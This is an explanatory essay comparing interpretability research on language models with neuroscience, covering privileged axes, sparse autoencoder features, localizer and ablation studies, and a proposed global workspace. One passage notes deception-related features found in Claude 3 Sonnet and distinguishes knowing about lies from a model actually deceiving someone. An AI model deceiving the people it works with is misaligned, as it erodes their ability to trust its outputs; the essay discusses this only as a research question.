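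*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) uses the same tool to study how deep-learning models relate to the brain. Van Dyck and colleagues used a related method on face and body areas, but they looked for far fewer patterns than there were voxels, so their analysis could not have shown that the features outnumber the neurons.

Brain recordings are also harder to use than the activity of an artificial network because they usually cover only a small sample of an area's neurons and a limited set of things the animal sees. If an autoencoder found 2,000 features in 500 recorded neurons, the whole area could still have many more neurons than features.

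### Does it matter which neuron does what?

If features are directions, individual neurons may not matter much. If a researcher rotates a layer's activity so that each new axis blends many units, the distances between activity patterns stay the same, and a linear readout with adjusted weights works as well as before. A population of neurons like B and C is a rotated version of a population with pure selectivity.

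Elhage and colleagues point out that many layers would behave differently if their activity were rotated. A ReLU, for example, acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' own axes special, and features may line up with them. Interpretability researchers call this a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment. When new activation functions singled out different axes, the network's activity clustered around those axes instead of around the individual units.

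Real neurons have a constraint like that of a ReLU because, as in Dorrell and colleagues' model, their firing rates can't fall below zero.

Neuroscientists have tested whether the brain's axes are special too. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, an abstract for work that first appeared in 2024, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) noted that popular methods analyse the geometry of a population and ignore the preferences of individual neurons, and asked whether those preferences are really arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) report that Khosla's team found that the original axes of sensory cortex, and of artificial networks for vision and hearing, matched those of other systems more closely than randomly rotated axes did.

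De Varda and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on 12 language models. For each voxel in the brain's language network, they found the model unit whose activity best matched the voxel's on some sentences, then measured how well the pair matched on other sentences. They repeated the process after rotating the model's activity. If the units were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference.

| Comparison | Original axes | Randomly rotated axes |
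|---|---|---|
| Between language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Models with brain scans, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Models with brain scans, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The numbers are average correlations. Rotation lowered the match in all 12 comparisons between models, and for all 12 models in both sets of scans. The differences are small, and the correlations with the brain are close to zero even for the original axes. The researchers also found rotations that matched much better than the original axes. They conclude that the original axes are "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best possible.

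De Varda and colleagues point out that a polysemantic unit can still lie on a special axis, because it can prefer some information more strongly than a random combination of units would. Polysemantic units are therefore not a reason to ignore individual units altogether. The brain scans, like all fMRI, provide less evidence about individual neurons.

It is less clear why axes would agree across systems. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes this to the constraints of the task, and gives the example of artificial networks whose early units respond to edges much as cells in V1 do. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that networks with no interest in faces or food also develop units that prefer particular categories, so the importance of faces and food to people may not explain why brains have units for them. It proposes instead that special axes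 help a network do its task once activation functions have made the axes unequal.

If neurons mixed variables only because of random connections, each individual should have its own mixtures, and one brain's axes should match another's no better than rotated axes would. The results from sensory cortex are evidence against this in those areas. But most of the evidence for mixed selectivity comes from prefrontal and parietal cortex, where the mixtures could still differ between animals.

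## What picture of the brain do interpretability researchers use, and does their work depend on it?

Interpretability researchers use more than one picture of the brain. Some look inside language models for counterparts of the brain's specialised regions. Others compare a model's features to population codes, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic have compared part of a model to a theory of conscious access. Most of the findings would hold even if these comparisons were wrong, because the evidence comes from tests on the network itself. A comparison matters more when it determines which groups of units researchers look for, or how they search for them.

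Nobody seems to have counted how often interpretability papers appeal to the brain. Barez and colleagues trace the field's history to early work on distributed representations and sparse coding, but they organise their long survey by method and have no chapter on comparisons with the brain. The papers below are a small sample, chosen mostly because they mention the brain, so they can show how researchers use such comparisons but not how common the comparisons are.

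### Specialised regions

In 2021, Chelsea Voss and colleagues studied image networks in which some layers consist of separate parallel branches. Units with related functions tended to be in the same branch, and the researchers compared the branches to brain regions. In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark applied a possible cause of the brain's modularity to artificial networks. They gave each unit a position in space and penalised long connections during training, which made the networks' separate parts easier to see.

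Later researchers have also built brain-like divisions into networks on purpose. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model whose experts had brain-like specialities. The model reasoned as well as before and was easier to interpret and steer. The paper also describes image networks from Dobs and colleagues (2022) that learned to recognise both faces and objects and split into two parts without being designed to.

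The comparison is most developed for language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) pointed out that researchers can predict activity in the human language network from a language model's internal activity, though it did not claim a one-to-one match.

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) borrowed a method from brain imaging. Fedorenko's group finds a person's language regions by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words, a test neuroscientists call a localizer. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words and picked out the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. In one model with 131,072 units, the top 1% would be about 1,300.

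They then ablated (disabled) these units to see what changed. Ablating the top 1% left the models unable to finish "The quick brown fox", and one of them wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the researchers ablated the same number of random units, four of the five models in their examples still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog", and the fifth wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb". Ablating only 0.125% of the units considerably harmed grammar and other language skills in the ten models tested.

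The researchers tried the same approach with two other brain networks. The multiple demand network responds to almost any difficult task, and the theory of mind network responds when people think about what others believe. Only three of ten models had units that seemed specialised for difficult reasoning, and four had units that seemed specialised for social reasoning.

People can lose most of their language and still reason, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at every task given in words. An article from EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the researchers work, is less careful and quotes them as calling the effect of removing the units "very similar" to a stroke that damages language and leaves everything else intact.

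Han and colleagues chose their units differently and got a more brain-like result. They tested six models on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The models had 24 to 123 billion parameters (adjustable values). Each domain corresponds to a brain network that neuroscientists have found with fMRI.

Every problem in a task came in two versions with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues scored each neuron like this:

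score = (activity on version 1 − activity on version 2) × effect of the neuron on the answer

The last term is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly. Suppose two neurons each have an activity of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key". If the first raises the preference for "are" by 0.2 per unit of activity, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. If the second has no effect on the answer, its score is 0. So a neuron gets a nonzero score only if its activity differs between the two words and affects the answer.

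For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, then measured the overlap between pairs of tasks. They repeated this with other cut-offs. The table shows their results converted into the approximate share of neurons that two tasks have in common.

| Neurons kept for each task | Shared by two tasks in the same domain | Shared by two tasks in different domains | Expected by chance |
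|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 23% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Top 0.1% | 23% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Top 5% | 25% | 19% | 5% |

With a strict cut-off, tasks share about four times as many neurons within a domain as across domains, but the difference shrinks as the cut-off loosens. Han and colleagues explain that looser cut-offs include less specialised neurons, and that some of the shrinking is mathematically inevitable. How distinct the domains look therefore depends on the researcher's cut-off, as it does on a brain map. Even at 0.1%, tasks from different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance, which suggests that the model also has some general-purpose neurons.

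To test whether the neurons affected accuracy, the researchers then gave a model one task while setting the top neurons for another task to the values they would have had on the wrong version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 when they came from different domains. The evidence was weakest for social reasoning, where changing the neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 on the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

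Shared vocabulary, such as words for feelings in social problems and for materials in physical ones, does not seem to fully explain why tasks share neurons. The older model GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a split between language and everything else. Han and colleagues also found that similarity between the prompts did not fully account for the overlap.

Han's result for language seems to contradict AlKhamissi's. In Han's study, interfering with the top language neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by less than half a point. The most likely explanation is that the two teams meant different things by "language". AlKhamissi's contrast finds units that distinguish sentences from nonsense, and a model needs those units for every task in words. Six of Han's eight language tasks test details such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, and a model can get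 those wrong and still understand the question.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) makes a similar comparison for parts of speech in the model Llama-3. Ablating the key neurons for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%. The chosen neurons therefore matter, but a comparison with random neurons can't show whether the verb neurons matter only for verbs.

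### Lobes of features

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) looked for brain-like organisation among features rather than units. Its researchers took the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a language model and counted how often each pair was active in the same piece of text. One of their measures was the phi coefficient, which is 0 if two features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For example, if two features each occur in 100 of 1,000 texts, phi is 0 when they occur together in 10 texts, as chance would predict, and 0.44 when they occur together in 50.

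The researchers used these counts to sort the features into groups they called "lobes". They then tested whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions in the network's activity, against the null hypothesis that related features are spread evenly. Features that occurred together tended to lie close together, and the phi coefficient predicted their positions best. A lobe for code and mathematics appeared with every measure.

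The word "lobe" suggests more than this. A lobe of the brain is a piece of tissue that a surgeon can remove or a stroke can damage, whereas a lobe of features is a set of directions. Many directions can involve the same units, so ablating some of the units might damage several lobes at once. Features can also be active in the same texts without working together. For example, a feature for square brackets and one for the word "theorem" could both be active in technical documents without either affecting the other.

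### Features without regions

Other interpretability work is closer to the neuroscience of distributed codes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active at a time on average. The active features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

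Templeton and colleagues justified the method with two hypotheses about artificial networks, superposition and the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. They did not appeal to the brain, and both hypotheses could be true of artificial networks but false of brains.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses neuroscience to question whether each concept has one feature. An animal's place cells jointly represent its position, which varies continuously, and cells in primary visual cortex similarly divide up the continuous range of edge angles. If a language model represents some concepts like this, a group of features may together represent one continuous concept, and labeling each feature separately would miss it.

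This idea comes from neuroscience, but an experimenter can test it by checking whether a group of features changes smoothly as something like the date in a sentence changes.

### A global workspace

The most ambitious comparison came in July 2026, when *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, compared part of a language model to the mental activity that people are conscious of. People can't observe the processing that lets them recognise a face or keep their balance, but they can describe a plan, hold it in mind and reason about it. According to the global workspace theory, the brain makes a small amount of information available for describing, remembering and reasoning, while most processing stays automatic and hidden. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language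 Models* acknowledges that a version of this theory "inspired much of our work".

The theory resembles Fodor's division between automatic input systems and central systems that can use information from anywhere.

MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool the researchers built. For each pattern of activity inside the model, the lens measures its average effect, across many contexts, on the words the model later produces. The patterns that the lens picks out make up the "J-space". *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary of the work, explains that once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what the summary calls its "higher-order cognitive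 functions".

These results don't depend on whether people have a global workspace, but global workspace theory shaped which properties the researchers looked for. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's paper changed partly in response to their questions.

The theory holds that people can report what is in the workspace. The lens selects patterns by their effect on the model's words, so the model's ability to report them follows partly from the method. Flexible use is better evidence, because a pattern could influence the next word without helping the model answer several different questions.

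The J-space is a set of activity patterns within a band of middle layers, much like the subspaces in monkey prefrontal cortex, so the comparison also doesn't require a separate region. The paper therefore combines a division of labour similar to Fodor's with a distributed code.

### What each paper takes from the brain

| Paper | What it takes from neuroscience | Would its main finding stand without the comparison? |
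|---|---|---|
| Voss and colleagues | A name for specialised branches | Yes |
| Liu, Gan and Tegmark | The idea of penalising long connections | Yes |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | The localizer method and three brain networks | Yes, except for the claim that the model's language units resemble the brain's |
| Han and colleagues | The four domains | Mostly, but not the claim that the model "mirrors" the brain |
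| *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* | An analogy for grammar neurons | Yes |
| *The Geometry of Concepts* | The word "lobe" | Yes |
| Templeton and colleagues | Nothing in its argument for the method | Yes |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* | Examples of continuous population codes | Yes |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | The properties to test for | Yes for the experiments, but not for the name |

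The papers that look for specialised networks in models take their picture of the brain mostly from fMRI and studies of patients with brain damage. Han's main paper cites the fusiform face area and Fedorenko's language studies but none of the recordings of mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex. Its picture is accurate for large regions but leaves out most of what neuroscientists have found in single cells. The researchers' claim is about which abilities go together, so fMRI is a reasonable source for it. The omission would matter if they had claimed that models and brains are alike at the level of neurons.

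### Naming a unit by its strongest response

An easy way to label a unit is to collect the inputs that activate it most and describe what they have in common. This works if the unit responds to only one thing, but the label can be misleading if it responds to several.

Suppose a unit's activity is 10 for text about bridges, 3 for recipes and 0 for everything else. In a sample of a million texts, 100 are about bridges and 10,000 are recipes. The 20 texts with the strongest responses will all be about bridges, so a researcher would call it a bridge unit. But 99% of the texts that activate it are recipes.

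Units in superposition are an extreme case of mixed selectivity, because every unit in a small network can respond to every feature. Labelling neurons by what they specialise in may be a problem in brains too, where Fusi regards specialised neurons as the exceptions.

Templeton and colleagues checked their feature labels in several ways. They showed the 20 texts that activated each feature most strongly, but also examined weaker responses and a random sample. They asked another AI model to rate how well each label fitted the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact match). They also changed the strength of a feature to see whether the model's behaviour changed in line with the label. They had chosen these features because their labels were straightforward, so success with them doesn't show that most features have good labels.

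A label that accurately describes a feature's inputs can also be misleading about what the network does. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception, but warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature that becomes active when the model reads a spy novel might deserve the label "deception" without being involved when the model deceives someone. Shi and colleagues make the general point that a network need not use a feature that researchers can describe well. They grade claims about a feature, from its presence in the network's activity up to an explanation of the computation. The stronger claims require researchers to intervene on the feature and measure what changes.

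Direct evidence shows that a strong response can be a poor guide to function. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) extended the localizer method to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They looked for theory-of-mind units by comparing responses to 10 stories in which a character has a false belief with responses to 10 stories about an outdated photograph or map. They looked for units for difficult reasoning by comparing responses to hard and easy arithmetic. They then set the activity of the top 1% of units to zero, and did the same with the 1% that responded least and with random units.

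Across the tests, ablating the units that responded most strongly did not do significantly more damage than ablating the others. It should have done the most damage if the strongest responses identified the important units. On a set of mathematics problems, ablating the units that responded least did significantly more damage than ablating the top units or the random ones.

One possible reason is that these units can have negative activity, so the "lowest" units may be strongly active in the negative direction, and setting them to zero would be a large change. The localizers may also have been too narrow, as Jamaa and colleagues suggest, since their arithmetic included only addition and subtraction. Either way, it would have been a mistake to call the top units "mathematics units".

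The J-space supports the same conclusion. Its patterns affect reasoning even though they are smaller than other patterns in the model's activity, so a researcher who looked only at the largest patterns could miss them.

### Inferring a module from what breaks

Ablation is better evidence than a strong response, because it can show that the network needs the part that was removed. But losing an ability after ablation doesn't show that the removed part handled only that ability. Plaut's damaged reading network lost either abstract or concrete words, although no part of it handled only one kind.

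Jamaa and colleagues found a more basic problem when they ablated units in large models. Ablating the units for hard arithmetic lowered accuracy on each of three sets of theory of mind questions more than ablating the theory of mind units did. A researcher who had ablated only the theory of mind units might have concluded from the drop in accuracy that the models had a theory of mind module.

The results of ablating AlKhamissi's language units can also be misread. The models failed at every task in words, perhaps because they had lost their input, which is a simpler explanation than the units doing everything. Similarly, cutting the cable to a computer's keyboard stops the user from writing letters and doing sums, even though the keyboard performs neither task.

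The method of ablation matters too. Setting a unit's activity to zero can push the network into a state it never normally enters. For instance, a unit whose activity is always between 4.9 and 5.1 gives later layers almost no information about the input. But setting it to zero changes its activity by 25 times its normal range, and the network might fail just because later layers can't process such an unusual value.

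Han and colleagues therefore preferred to replace a neuron's activity with its activity on another version of the problem. To check whether this choice mattered, they compared it with setting the activity to zero and setting it to its average in one model. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Activity from the other version | Average activity | Zero |
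|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 and 0.4 | 6.2 and 0.6 | 8.5 and 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 and 2.7 | 8.0 and 0.6 | 6.2 and 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 and 3.6 | 1.8 and 0.6 | 3.7 and 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 and 1.5 | 1.9 and 0.6 | 1.5 and 0.6 |

The size of the effect varied up to eightfold depending on the method, so a single figure for how much a model relies on some neurons means little. But every method did more damage within the domain than outside it. Replacing activity with the other version's does the most damage because it gives the model wrong information instead of only removing information.

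Han found specialisation even with zeroing, so zeroing is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Han's and Jamaa's results. How the teams chose their units probably matters more. Jamaa's team picked the units that responded most strongly, and Han's team picked those with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The studies also differed in their tasks, models, number of units ablated and where in the network those units were, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

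The J-space experiment needs similar care. A model that still chats normally but can't reason may have lost a workspace, or it may have lost something that every task uses but hard tasks need more of, just as an injured knee affects running more than walking. The case for a workspace would be stronger if researchers could also find patterns whose removal damages fluency but spares reasoning. Han's team reports something similar: interfering with language neurons produced grammatical errors but largely preserved reasoning. But that work used different models and a different method, so the two results don't yet form a double dissociation.

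### Testing a network without the brain

Interpretability researchers have a good reply to these concerns. They can read every unit in a network, whereas a neuroscientist records from a small sample of cells or averages the activity of about a million neurons in each voxel. They can also damage a network, restore it exactly and damage it again somewhere else, while a neuropsychologist has to rely on the injuries that patients happen to have.

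Han's experiment would be impossible in people. The team interfered with the neurons for each of 46 tasks and tested the effect on each of the other 45, for 2,070 combinations. The pattern of effects was similar across models from four families. The team chose which neurons to alter by their estimated importance, not by reference to the brain. Two grammar tasks would therefore still share more neurons in these models than a grammar task and a physics task, even if the human language network turned out not to exist.

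Jamaa's study is an example of the same advantage. AlKhamissi and Martin Schrimpf worked on both the original localizer study and the one that cast doubt on using the method to study reasoning. They could run the check within a year or so, on more models and with better controls, because the networks were available and ablation takes little compute. The theory of mind localizer reliably identifies the relevant regions in people, but the only way to find out whether it would do so in language models was to try it.

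Even with complete access to a model, researchers have to choose what to test, so ideas about the brain can still influence the results. Han's 46 tasks all belong to domains that neuroscientists had already separated, and 20 of them involve formal reasoning. To check the domains, the researchers used a computer to sort the tasks into four groups by their shared neurons, without the labels. The groups matched the four domains well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. This is good evidence that the division is real for these tasks. But a model might also have a specialised group of neurons for something that no one has looked for in people, such as formatting tables or switching between languages, and these tasks would not reveal it. Han and colleagues note that neuroscientists have not tested many of the tasks in the brain, so some of the assignments are educated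 guesses.

*The Geometry of Concepts* avoids this problem by grouping features that occur together rather than starting from a list of abilities. This could find unfamiliar groups, though it would take an ablation experiment to show what they do.

The comparison matters when researchers use a network to draw conclusions about brains. Han and colleagues argue that specialisation doesn't require pressure to save energy, because nothing in a language model's training penalises it for using many neurons. They suggest that specialisation arises because different kinds of reasoning would otherwise interfere with one another, both when the model runs and when it learns. Their first claim is sound if specialisation in language models is like specialisation in brains. But energy could still be the main reason brains specialise, even if artificial networks do so for another reason.

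Language models also learn from text that people wrote. Novels, code and textbooks may already separate kinds of thinking the way human brains do, so the similarity might come from the training data rather than from a general principle of intelligence. A network trained without human text would be a better test of that principle.

AlKhamissi and colleagues used linear regression to test how well their language units predicted activity in the human language network. The units did better than random ones, but the advantage was clear only when the researchers used a small share of the units. Liu and colleagues show that superposition lowers regression scores even when two systems have identical features, so a low score doesn't show that a model represents language differently from a person.

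Han and colleagues propose a more demanding use of the comparison, in which researchers would predict from a model's neurons which brain network a new task will engage, then scan people doing the task. A failed prediction would be evidence against the similarity between models and brains, but not against the domains that Han and colleagues found in the models.
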